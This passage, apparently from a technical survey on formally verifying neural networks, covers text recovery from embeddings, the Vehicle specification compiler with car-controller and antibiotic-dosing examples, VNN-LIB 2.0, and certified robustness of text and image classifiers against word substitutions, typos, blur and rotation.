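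Vec2text can also recover text from newer commercial encoders' embeddings. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied it to texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 24.5 per cent of general instructions and 47.4 per cent of health-related ones, ignoring capitalisation. These rates are lower than the 92 per cent above, but the tests allowed only five rounds of correction and used a simpler search. Under the same conditions, vec2text recovered only 11.1 and 14.8 per cent with the older GTR-base.

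Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only language models, which predict the next token from the preceding ones, are almost always *injective*. This means that different prompts give different vectors at the last token, so in principle each vector identifies its prompt. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between these vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by showing that some parameters give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting parameters therefore give different vectors with probability one, and the paper also proves that gradient descent does not make them equal later.

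The proof assumes smooth activation functions, a finite vocabulary and exact arithmetic, but the experiments agree with it. In each model tested, no two of 100,000 prompts had the same vector, across about five billion comparisons. The researchers also wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until the resulting vector matches. On the small language model GPT-2, it recovered every token of 100 test prompts. SipIt needs the vectors from every position in the prompt, but a sentence classifier usually receives just one. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the final vector to future work.

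The theorem doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which is not a decoder-only model, and some encoders give different sentences the same vector by design. For example, an encoder that converts its input to lower case gives "Are you one?" and "are you one?" the same vector. Even so, someone who has the embedding of a short text can often recover the text, and this evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that an embedding hides its sentence.

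### Why recovering text does not fill the region

Casadio and colleagues are still right about regions, because "invertible" has two meanings, which *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes. In the strict sense, a function is invertible only if it is both injective and *surjective*, meaning that every possible output comes from some input. In the looser sense, which text-recovery research uses, it is enough to recover the inputs that people actually use. But a verifier works with all of R, where nearly every vector is a hole, meaning that no input produces it, and injectivity does not rule out holes.

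Mishra and colleagues studied *steering*, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal state. They proved, under assumptions much like those of Nikolaou and colleagues, that the shifted state almost surely matches no prompt. The result holds for random shifts and for the usual kind, calculated as the difference between the model's average states on two sets of prompts. When they ran SipIt on steered states, it found no match. An ε-ball around a sentence's embedding contains every point reached by shifting the embedding in any direction by up to ε. Steering concerns the internal states of decoder-only models, but the counting argument leads to the same conclusion for any encoder.

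A decoder can return a text for a hole even if no text has its embedding there. Vec2text returns a sentence for any vector because it searches for the closest match it can find, but that sentence has its own, different embedding, and the classifier may handle it correctly. SipIt returns the original sentence every time, provided that each error in the vectors it receives is less than half the distance to the nearest competing candidate. A very small ball can therefore decode perfectly at every point and still contain only one sentence. In the final layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest of the 100,000 prompts were 0.62 apart, so a ball of radius 0.6 around any one of them would have contained none of the others.

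In larger regions, the decoder no longer recovers text accurately. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of GTR-base embeddings, and the word overlap between the recovered and original texts fell to 13 per cent of its previous level. These embeddings have 768 coordinates and length 1, so the noise moves a vector by about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. The corners of a hyper-rectangle that allows each coordinate to change by up to 0.01 are equally far from its centre.

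A developer can still check an individual counterexample by decoding it to the nearest sentence, embedding that sentence again and running the classifier on the result. If the sentence belongs to S and the classifier misclassifies it, the developer has found a real fault. If the classifier gets it right, the original counterexample may be spurious, or the decoder may have missed a sentence that would have exposed a fault.

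## Compiling specifications when the embedding is a known formula

When the embedding is a simple formula, such as one that normalises a distance, a program can use algebra to translate a requirement in metres into a query for the verifier. Vehicle is one such program, and its developers demonstrate it on the car in a crosswind.

### The car and its controller

A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a changing wind pushes it sideways. At each time step, a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The controller is a small neural network that takes the current and previous readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. Daggitt and colleagues want to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor error stays within its limit.

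For this to hold, it is enough that the controller satisfies one condition. If the current reading x and the previous reading x′ both lie between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, then

|c(x, x′) + 2x − x′| < 1.25,

where c(x, x′) is the controller's output.

The number 1.25 looks arbitrary, but it follows from how the car moves. In the model, each new position is the old position plus the velocity plus the wind speed. If the car was at p′ and is now at p, it moved by p − p′ in the last step. With no change in wind or velocity, it would move by the same amount again and reach 2p − p′. Adding the controller's correction and a wind shift w gives

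next position = 2p − p′ + c(x, x′) + w.

The controller has only the sensor readings, and using 2x − x′ in place of 2p − p′ introduces an error of up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres. The wind shift can add another 1 metre. So if the condition holds, the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, and the car is still on the road. A car on the road produces readings within 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 metres of the centre, so the condition applies again at the next step and at every step after that. Daggitt and colleagues carry out this induction in Agda as the first of their three lemmas.

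The remaining step is to show that the trained network meets the condition. But the network receives the normalised readings (x + 4)/8 and (x′ + 4)/8, not readings in metres.

### From metres to a query

The Vehicle specification for the car is about twenty lines long. It declares a network with two inputs and one output, without describing its internal structure. It defines the embedding as a function called "normalise" and states the controller's condition in metres. The unembedding function does nothing, because the network's output is already a change in velocity.

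A specification is much easier to check in its original units. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Efficient compilation of expressive problem space specifications to neural network solvers*, give the example of a rule that if an object is more than 100 metres away, the braking force should be less than 250 newtons. In normalised numbers, the rule might become "if the distance is more than 0.7514, the force should be less than 0.1123".

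The compiler turns the car's specification into queries in four steps:

1. It expands every definition until only arithmetic, logic and calls to the network remain. Programmers call this step normalisation too, but it has nothing to do with rescaling measurements.
2. It turns the requirement into a search for a violation. The condition holds for all readings exactly when there are no readings within 3.25 metres for which c(x, x′) + 2x − x′ is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25.
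3. It replaces the call to the network with variables, x₀ and x₁ for the inputs and y for the output, and records the equations x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (x′ + 4)/8.
4. It solves these equations for the metres, which gives x = 8x₀ − 4 and x′ = 8x₁ − 4, and substitutes the results everywhere else. This is *Gaussian elimination*, the usual method for solving simultaneous linear equations.

After the last step, the bounds −3.25 ≤ 8x₀ − 4 ≤ 3.25 become 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625, and x₁ has the same bounds. The expression in the condition becomes

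y + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4.

Moving the 4 to the other side leaves two ways to violate the condition:

- y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25
- y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75

Vehicle sends each of these, with the input bounds, to the verifier Marabou. If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies the condition in metres.

In exact arithmetic, the region produced by this translation contains the embedding of every pair of readings in the requirement and no other vectors, so every counterexample corresponds to a real pair of readings. This depends on the specification using the same formula as the car's software.

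Larger specifications need more work to compile. A comparison may contain an "if", which the compiler moves outwards and splits into two cases, and one network's output may be another's input. An image network may have thousands of inputs, all rescaled by the same formula. Solving thousands of identical equations one at a time would be extremely slow, so the compiler treats the whole image as one variable, solves one equation and substitutes once. It breaks the image into separate numbers only when the specification refers to them individually.

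### Eliminating a variable that has no equation

Sometimes there are more quantities in the specification than inputs to the network. Suppose a network receives only the total weight T of two bags, and the specification limits each bag to between 0 and 20 kilograms. If the bags weigh a and b, the equation T = a + b allows the compiler to replace a with T − b. No equation is left for b, only inequalities:

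b ≥ 0, b ≥ T − 20, b ≤ 20, b ≤ T.

*Fourier–Motzkin elimination* removes b by comparing every lower bound with every upper bound. A suitable b exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds an upper bound, so the four inequalities above become 0 ≤ 20, 0 ≤ T, T − 20 ≤ 20 and T − 20 ≤ T. The first and last are always true, and the other two give 0 ≤ T ≤ 40, the range the verifier should check.

The method is exact, but the number of inequalities can grow very quickly. Eliminating a variable with four lower bounds and four upper bounds produces 4 × 4 = 16 inequalities. If the inequalities keep splitting evenly, eliminating three more variables produces 64, then 1,024, then 262,144. *FMplex* (Nalbach, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2023) describes the worst case as doubly exponential in the number of eliminated variables and notes that many of the new inequalities are redundant. Its own method considers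 one case for each lower bound, assuming that bound is the largest, which reduces the growth to singly exponential.

The worst case should rarely occur in Vehicle, because the compiler uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination only when it can't find an equation for a quantity in the specification. In the compiler paper, Daggitt and colleagues expect that each quantity will usually be an input to the network, as the car's readings are, and so will have its own equation.

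### Turning counterexamples back into metres

The compiler stores the queries as the leaves of a tree, whose other nodes combine the results with "and" or "or". The tree matters when a specification mixes claims about all inputs with claims about some input. For example, "the output is always positive, or it is below −5 for some input" is true if the search for a non-positive output fails or the search for an output below −5 succeeds. So the compiler must also record whether a solution to each query would count for or against the property.

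When Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle uses the equations from the fourth step to convert it back to the original units. Suppose Marabou returns x₀ = 0.5, x₁ = 0.75 and y = 0. These values violate the condition because 0 + 16 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.75 = 2, which is less than 2.75. After conversion, the current reading is 0 metres, the previous reading was 2 metres, and the controller has left the velocity unchanged.

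Now the problem is easy to understand. The car appears to be moving sideways at 2 metres per step and is heading for position −2. With the worst sensor errors and wind shift, it could end up at −3.75, which is off the road. The controller should have steered against the movement.

### Training with the same specification

Vehicle also compiles the specification into the loss function for training. It uses *differentiable logic*, which replaces "true" and "false" with a number that measures how badly a statement fails. In DL2, one of the five versions Vehicle supports, a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), which is zero if the statement is true and otherwise equals the size of the violation. "And" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication because a product is zero whenever one of its factors is.

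Ignoring the difference between < and ≤, the car's loss for one pair of readings is

max(v − 1.25, 0) + max(−1.25 − v, 0), where v = y + 2x − x′.

In the counterexample above, v is −2, so the loss is 0 + 0.75 = 0.75. Training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Vehicle uses the limits on the readings to decide which readings to sample during training, but the limits don't contribute to the loss. Developers can combine the loss with ordinary training on examples or use it to fine-tune a finished network.

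A loss of zero on the sampled readings does not prove that the network satisfies the condition, since it may violate it on readings that were not sampled, so the verifier still has to check the network. Daggitt and colleagues describe training that guarantees a specification as an open problem. Cordeiro and colleagues note that other training methods offer stronger guarantees of robustness but usually support fewer kinds of property.

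### Passing the result to a theorem prover

Vehicle connects the Agda proof that the car stays on the road to Marabou's proof about the network by generating Agda code. In this code, the network is a *postulate*, a function with a declared type but no definition. The code also contains the controller's condition, with an instruction in place of its proof to check through Vehicle whether Marabou has proved it. The induction in the Agda proof can then use the condition like any other lemma.

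People who write proofs in Agda may recheck them several times a minute, and running Marabou each time would be too slow. Vehicle therefore stores Marabou's results in a *proof cache*, together with a hash of the network file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash, so if someone retrains the network, the hashes no longer match and the Agda proof fails until the new network passes verification.

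Vehicle also has to handle two kinds of truth when it compiles a specification to Agda. Agda, like most programming languages, can evaluate a condition such as x ≤ 0 to true or false. It can't evaluate a claim about every input to a network it can't access, so it treats the claim as a proposition that needs a proof. Vehicle's users write both in the same way, and the compiler determines which kind each one is. If a specification uses the same "not" function for both kinds, the compiler produces two versions of the function.

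In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues extend the export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, an industrial theorem prover, and prove the car safe in all three as well as in Agda. Only the Agda and Rocq versions use the proof cache so far. Isabelle/HOL and Imandra users have to make sure themselves that the network in use is still the one they verified.

### What the soundness proofs cover

An error in the compiler could make Marabou prove the wrong statement. To reduce that risk, Daggitt and colleagues formally defined Vehicle's core language, its loss functions and its queries. They proved in Agda that the translations to loss functions and to queries are sound, and that the two results are equivalent in a general sense. This addresses the risk that a developer might train a network for one property and verify another.

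These proofs cover a mathematical description of the compiler, not the separate Haskell program that people run. They also assume exact arithmetic, so the floating-point mismatch remains. In 2025, the export to theorem provers had no formal proof. The 2026 paper adds a short written proof that the main translation step preserves meaning, but the proof assumes that the type-checker and several other parts of the compiler are correct.

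The theorem prover also relies on Marabou being correct. A verifier can reduce this reliance by producing a *proof certificate*, which is evidence for its result that can be checked by a simpler program. Marabou can produce certificates for several activation functions, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues, its own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, and a more precise checker written in Imandra is slower. Vehicle doesn't yet pass certificates to the theorem prover, so the Agda proof that the car is safe still assumes that Vehicle and Marabou are right about the network.

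### What Vehicle cannot compile

Vehicle makes specifications easier to write, but it can prove only what Marabou can. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so the embedding formula must also be linear. The formula can multiply by constants and add, but it can't cube a measurement or take its logarithm. Someone who needs a nonlinear conversion has to find a linear condition that implies the original requirement.

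The verifier also cannot handle *alternating quantifiers*, which combine "for every" with "there exists", as in "for every velocity change there is a pair of readings that produces it". It can search for one violation, but here it would have to show that, for some velocity change, every possible pair of readings fails. The compiler rejects such specifications and reports which part caused the problem, which is useful because some of Vehicle's example specifications are more than 300 lines long.

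The main obstacle in language and vision is still the lack of a precise definition of correct behaviour, and Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle is not easy to apply in either field for this reason. Vehicle allows one network to feed another, so a user could declare a sentence encoder as a second network, but there would still be no precise definition of correct behaviour, and the verifier would also have to analyse a language model.

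### CAISAR and DNNV

CAISAR and DNNV also offer more convenient specification languages than VNN-LIB. DNNV's language builds on Python, and CAISAR's builds on WhyML, a language for verifying conventional software. Both tools focus on making one specification work with many verifiers. CAISAR does this better than Vehicle because it supports far more verifiers and can combine several of them on one problem. Like Vehicle, it can read a dataset and apply a robustness property to each item.

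Cordeiro and colleagues, a group that includes developers of both Vehicle and CAISAR, compare the languages and criticise DNNV's for lacking quantifiers and strong typing. Vehicle's type-checker can catch a specification that gives a network the wrong number of values, but CAISAR's can't, because its types don't record the size of an input.

Neither CAISAR nor DNNV translates requirements from the problem space, and Daggitt and colleagues consider this translation the most important feature missing from such languages. If the formula is linear, a simple workaround is to add it to the network as an extra first layer, so that the network takes inputs in metres and the query can use metres too. For the car, this would produce an equally good query. But the developer would be verifying a different network file from the original, and would still have to write the loss function and the theorem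 prover's version by hand.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Most verifiers need a query in VNN-LIB, whatever language the specification was written in, and version 1.0 of that format has restricted which properties they can check. Suppose a braking network should never brake harder when an obstacle is further away. Checking this property, called *monotonicity*, means comparing the network's outputs for two distances. The query therefore needs two copies of the network, but version 1.0 allows only one network, with one input and one output.

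Developers worked around this by merging the copies into one large network before verification. Roy and colleagues object that the merged network isn't the one that runs. Merging also prevents the verifier from reusing bounds, so it may have to recalculate the same bounds for each copy.

| | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in a query | One | Any number, including copies of the same network |
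| Inputs and outputs per network | One of each | Any number |
| Values inside the network | Not available | Available by name |
| Type of number | Not stated | Declared for each input and output |
| Formal syntax and meaning | None | Both, written in Agda |

In version 2.0, a query can state that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights. The second option is useful for checking that a network still behaves the same way after retraining. A query's author can also choose a number type called "real", which lets the verifier ignore floating-point rounding. The author then accepts that the result may be wrong for the running program, and this assumption is explicit in the query.

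The new version of VNN-LIB doesn't depend on any particular release of ONNX, the file format for the networks. Roy and colleagues list what any network format has to define, such as its number types and the function that each network computes, and define VNN-LIB's meaning in terms of that list. When ONNX changes, only the ONNX definitions need updating. ONNX still has no formal definition, so the meaning of a complete query remains partly informal.

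Several leading verification teams have committed to supporting version 2.0, and Roy and colleagues planned to introduce benchmarks in the new format at VNN-COMP 2026. Verifiers don't have to support every feature and can report which ones they accept.

Variables in VNN-LIB 2.0 still stand only for values in a network, so the format does not close the embedding gap by itself. A compiler first has to eliminate the variables measured in metres. Alternatively, the new format allows a developer to write the embedding formula as a small second network and require its output to equal the controller's input.

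### A controller for antibiotic doses

The car is a toy example, as its creators acknowledge. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic one, using Vehicle to verify a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too little of the drug may fail to cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys.

The network takes the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose every 12 hours. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons, and Sirman and colleagues trained it on simulated patients. The specification gives ranges in clinical units, such as 36.5 to 40 °C for temperature and 50 to 100 kilograms for weight. Vehicle normalizes these values using averages and standard deviations from the training data.

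The system property is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, L, however many doses the patient receives. Some tools can automatically analyse a network together with a model of its surroundings, but their approximation errors build up with each step, so they usually cover only a limited time. Sirman and colleagues instead looked for a condition on a single dose that would keep the patient safe indefinitely.

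In their model, a dose D produces the following concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (exp(−kₑt) − exp(−kₐt)).

Here kₐ and kₑ describe how quickly the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The formula isn't linear in time, so Marabou can't handle it. However, the concentration always peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and the height of the peak is the dose multiplied by a constant, K, that depends only on the patient. If c is the current concentration and d is the dose that the network chooses, it is enough to require that

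c + K·d ≤ L

for every c between 0 and L. This condition is linear, and time no longer appears in it.

The rest of the proof is in Rocq and resembles the argument about the car. As long as each dose comes after the previous one has peaked, the concentration from earlier doses can only fall. The total after a new dose is therefore at most c + K·d, which is within the limit. The same reasoning applies to the next dose. K contains exponentials that Vehicle can't represent exactly, so Sirman and colleagues separately calculated upper and lower bounds for them. Vehicle doesn't check those bounds, so they have to be checked in the Rocq proof.

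Sirman and colleagues had to change the specification because Marabou doesn't support strict inequalities. To prove that c + K·d ≤ L, the verifier has to search for a case where c + K·d > L. Searching for c + K·d ≥ L instead would also count a patient exactly at the limit as a violation, which could reject a safe network but wouldn't accept an unsafe one. They chose to prove the stronger condition c + K·d < L for concentrations up to 99 per cent of the limit. Above that, the network must output a dose smaller than a tiny constant. They treat such doses as zero, so the guarantee holds only if the dosing software rounds them down to zero.

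The network passed verification, and Sirman and colleagues describe Vancomycert as the first study to use Vehicle's whole process, from the verifier's queries to a proof that covers unlimited time. Daggitt and colleagues also include a medical device in their 2026 paper. They believe their proof is the first in a general-purpose theorem prover to show that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

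The guarantee covers only overdosing. A network that always gave a negligible dose would pass every check and leave the infection untreated, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients. The Rocq proof works for any patient, but the values of kₐ, kₑ and V are fixed when Vehicle compiles the specification, so the network needs a new check for each set of values. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections.

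The theorem also has a gap, because its total includes only the drug from the controller's doses. Any drug already in the blood at the start influences the first dose but isn't counted, so the theorem fully describes only patients who start with none. The same induction would probably work with the initial amount included, since that amount also falls over time, but this would be a different theorem. Marabou could not have found the gap, which is in the definition of the total concentration rather than in the network.

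## Specifying text edits and image transformations directly

Vehicle needs a formula for the requirement, and nobody has a formula for all the sentences that mean the same as a given one. People can, however, list changes that they expect to preserve the meaning, such as replacing "film" with "movie" or tilting a photograph by up to five degrees. S is then the set of all inputs that these changes can produce from one known sentence or image. A program can calculate a region that is guaranteed to contain the embeddings of all these inputs, whereas a region fitted to a sample of paraphrases may miss paraphrases outside the sample.

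### Replacing words with synonyms

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each word in a text its own list of substitutes and allow any number of words to change at once. Take the sentence "The film was great". Suppose "film" may become "movie" or "picture", "great" may become "superb", and the other two words stay fixed. This gives 3 × 2 = 6 sentences. Suppose also that the network looks up each word in a table of two-number vectors:

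| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| film | (0.2, 0.8) |
| movie | (0.3, 0.6) |
| picture | (0.6, 0.7) |
| great | (0.9, 0.1) |
| superb | (0.7, 0.4) |

For each coordinate, Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest value among the permitted words. The second word's coordinates range over [0.2, 0.6] and [0.6, 0.8], and the fourth word's over [0.7, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.4]. Together with the fixed vectors for "the" and "was", these intervals form a hyper-rectangle that contains all six sentences. Bound propagation then computes bounds on the network's outputs over this hyper-rectangle. If the score for "positive" stays above the score for "negative" everywhere in it, the network labels all six sentences as positive.

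The hyper-rectangle also contains points that the specification doesn't include. For example, the vector (0.2, 0.6) lies in the second word's box but belongs to none of the three permitted words, so a violation there could be spurious. The extra points can also include the vectors of unlisted words. If "dull" had the vector (0.8, 0.3), it would fall inside the box for "great" and "superb", and the proof could succeed only if the network also labelled "The film was dull" as positive.

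Training can reduce this problem by moving the word vectors. Jia and colleagues pass the vectors through an extra trainable layer before computing the intervals, so the network can learn vectors whose boxes fit the permitted words tightly. When they left the layer out, or computed the intervals before it, they could certify at most 52.2 per cent of their development examples.

The method depends on each word having a fixed vector, regardless of its neighbours. An encoder such as Sentence-BERT mixes information from all the words, so the smallest and largest word coordinates don't directly give bounds on the sentence vector. The verifier has to start from the word vectors and analyse everything after them, a much larger job than checking only the small classifier in safeNLP.

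### Training networks that can be certified

Jia and colleagues tested the method on IMDB film reviews. Each word had at most eight substitutes, chosen from its nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps words with opposite meanings apart, and a language model filtered out substitutes that made the text implausible. The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions.

*Certified accuracy* is the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that every permitted version gets the same label. A convolutional network with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of 0.1 per cent. When Jia and colleagues trained the same kind of network to reduce an upper bound on its worst-case loss as well as its ordinary loss, certified accuracy rose to 74.2 per cent. A search for harmful substitutions reduced this network's accuracy to 75.0 per cent, so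 its accuracy under the worst permitted edits is between 74.2 and 75.0 per cent. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the search took more than three hours.

However, accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89 to 81 per cent. Adding randomly edited reviews to the training data, which needs less computation, worked much less well. The search reduced that network's accuracy to 35.2 per cent, and the bounds certified an accuracy of only 0.3 per cent. Loose bounds may explain some of the difference, but nobody can check all 10³¹ versions of a review to find out.

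### Limiting the number of edits

A hyper-rectangle cannot express a limit on how many words change. If only one word in "The film was great" may change, four of the six sentences remain, but the box still contains "The picture was superb", which changes two. The problem is worse for typos, which can occur at any character. A box that covers every way of making three typos would also allow a typo in every position.

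*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses a *simplex* instead. Its corners are the original sentence and every sentence with exactly one change. Each point inside is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that add up to 1. A sentence with two complete changes lies outside because it would need a weight of 1 for each change.

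To allow up to δ changes, Huang and colleagues move each corner δ times as far from the original. With δ = 2, "The picture was superb" lies halfway between the stretched corners for "picture" and "superb", so the simplex now includes it. The stretching also adds points that correspond to no sentence. For example, the corner for "picture" moves from (0.6, 0.7) to (1.0, 0.6), well outside the box around the three permitted words. To bound the first layer's outputs, they run each corner through the layer and record each neuron's smallest and largest values. They use ordinary intervals for the later layers.

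Their results show why a proof can be worth the effort. In one experiment, a network classified sentences from film reviews that could each contain up to three typos, where a typo replaced a character with one next to it on the keyboard. The researchers could still check every possible version of each sentence by brute force, although one sentence had 1,436,026 of them. They first tried adversarial training, which trains the network on harmful edits that an attack has found. The resulting network got 74.9 per cent of sentences right under the attack, but only 25.8 per cent when they checked every version, because the attack had missed most of the harmful typos. The network they trained with interval bounds scored 73.1 per cent on both tests. Its accuracy on unedited sentences was 74.2 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent after ordinary training.

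### Insertions and deletions

Deleting a word shifts all the later words, so a box with one fixed position per word no longer works. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents ARC, a method designed for this case. ARC applies to LSTMs, which are networks that read a text one word at a time and update a vector called the state after each word.

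Users describe each edit as a rule that matches some words and replaces them, and they set how many times each rule can apply at most. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) had introduced this rule language for training networks. In the ARC paper's example, the text is "to the movie". One rule deletes "to" or "the", and another replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies". If each rule applies at most once, there are three choices for the deletion ("to", "the" or neither) and three for the last word, which makes nine texts.

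ARC groups partial texts so that it doesn't have to run the network on each text separately. Partial texts belong to the same group if they cover the same number of original words, use the same edits and have the same length. If the first two original words are "to the" and one is deleted, the text so far is either "to" or "the". ARC computes the network's state for each, encloses both states in one box and continues from that box. The next word can also be a box, such as one around "film" and "movies". For a fixed set of rules, the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the text, even though the number of permitted texts can grow exponentially.

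Zhang and colleagues proved that the final box contains the final state of every permitted text, but merging states makes the box looser. If one coordinate lies in [1, 2] for some texts and in [10, 12] for others, the merged interval is [1, 12], which includes values between 2 and 10 that no text produces.

Word-style boxes would be useless for a rule that allows any character to change into any other. The box would contain every text of the same length, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. Their method, LipsLev, uses the *Levenshtein distance* instead of building a region. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. LipsLev uses the weights of a convolutional network to calculate a number G, which limits how much one such edit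 can change the gap between two class scores. If the correct class leads by 2.5 and G is 1, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.5 and cannot change the label, but three edits might.

LipsLev needs to run the network only once per text, but it fails to certify many robust texts. On short news articles, its best network had an accuracy of 74.8 per cent. Brute force showed that 62.07 per cent of the articles kept the correct label after any single edit, while LipsLev certified 38.8 per cent for one edit and 13.93 per cent for two. On a dataset of fake news, it certified 75.33 per cent for two edits, although the comparison used only 50 articles.

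### Certificates for transformers

Most of these results concern shallow networks. Interval bounds become looser with each layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that such bounds gave no usable certificate for the transformer BERT. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention two earlier methods that use tighter shapes to certify transformers without relying on probability, but only against synonym substitutions. They give three reasons why LipsLev doesn't extend easily to transformers. First, a single typo can change how the model divides the text into tokens. Second, transformers that read single characters instead of tokens do badly at tasks such as classifying film reviews. Third, a standard transformer has no finite limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes.

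*Randomised smoothing* can handle large networks because it doesn't analyse their internals. It runs the classifier on many random variants of a text and returns the most common label. Suppose the variants are made by deleting each word with a probability of 90 per cent, and 70 per cent of them receive the correct label. If one word in the original text is replaced, any variant in which that word is deleted stays the same, so the replacement affects at most 10 per cent of the variants. At least 60 per cent still receive the correct label, and the majority is unchanged. With two replacements, both words are deleted 81 per cent of the time, which leaves at least 51 per cent. With three, this lower bound drops to about 43 per cent, and the guarantee is lost.

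Recent work refines the choice of random edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies classifiers against insertions, deletions and replacements, and lets the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models and replaces random words with similar ones. The causal intervention paper smooths the model's internal representation instead. It reports certified accuracies against word substitutions of 76.45 per cent on IMDB and 90.58 per cent on Yelp reviews. The IMDB figure is close to Jia and colleagues' 74.2 per cent, but the two papers give different kinds of certificate.

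When the random edits apply to the text itself, there is no region of vectors, so spurious counterexamples cannot arise. But the guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original classifier, and each answer requires many runs of the model. The percentages are estimates from a sample, so a certificate can be wrong, and Casadio and colleagues put the usual probability of error at about 0.01 per cent.

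### Brightness, contrast and blur

Images are easier in one respect, because a few numbers can describe a change to every pixel. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader et al., 2019) represents changes of contrast and brightness as αξ + β, where ξ is the original pixel value. If α lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and β between −0.1 and 0.1, a pixel of value 0.5 ranges from 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 to 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65.

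Giving the verifier a separate interval for each pixel would allow images in which one pixel gets brighter while an identical pixel beside it gets darker. A simple remedy is to make α and β the inputs and add a first layer that computes the pixels from them. The original image is fixed, so each computed pixel is a linear function of α and β. If no value needs clipping to the range a screen can show, this layer produces exactly the permitted images.

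The same approach works for a simple blur. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the list of weights is the *convolution kernel*. The kernel can depend on a strength s. Take three pixels in a row, with values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and the kernel (s/3, 1 − 2s/3, s/3). The middle pixel becomes

0.2 · s/3 + 0.8 · (1 − 2s/3) + 0.5 · s/3 = 0.8 − 0.3s.

At s = 0 the pixel keeps its original value, and at s = 1 it becomes the average of the three pixel values, 0.5. Since the result is linear in s, the verifier has only one variable to handle, s, however many pixels the image has. A kernel that isn't linear in its parameter, such as a Gaussian blur of varying width, would need bounds on its weights.

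*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) includes blur in a query about a longer chain of networks. An encoder compresses an image for radio transmission, a decoder reconstructs it, and a classifier labels the result. In the paper's example, the verifier checks whether a red traffic light can be mistaken for a green or yellow one at any blur strength from 0 to 1 while there is also interference on the radio channel. The verifier receives the blur and all three networks as one large network, so the proof covers the whole path from the original image to the label.

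### Rotating an image

Rotation is harder because it moves pixels. A small rotation can change a pixel at the edge of a letter from black to white, so an ε-ball large enough to include the rotated image would also include a vast number of meaningless images.

To rotate an image by an angle φ, a program takes each pixel position in the new image and turns it back by φ to find the corresponding point in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixel values. For a fixed image, each new pixel value is therefore a complicated function of φ alone.

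The tool DeepG, from Balunović and colleagues, bounds this function with two straight lines, one below it and one above. They demonstrate it on one pixel of a handwritten digit, for angles between 0 and π/4 radians (45 degrees). To find the lower line, DeepG takes three steps:

1. It samples some angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line that fits most closely below these samples is 1.07 − 0.9φ.
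2. It checks the angles between the samples. The line is clearly wrong at φ = 0, where it gives 1.07, because no pixel value can exceed 1. DeepG calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change. If the gap is r at one angle and changes by at most L per radian, it is at least r − Lh at any angle within h of that one. By dividing the range into small pieces, DeepG finds that the line rises above the curve by at most 0.08, give or take a tolerance of 0.02.
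3. It lowers the line by 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1. The result, 0.97 − 0.9φ, is below the true pixel value at every angle.

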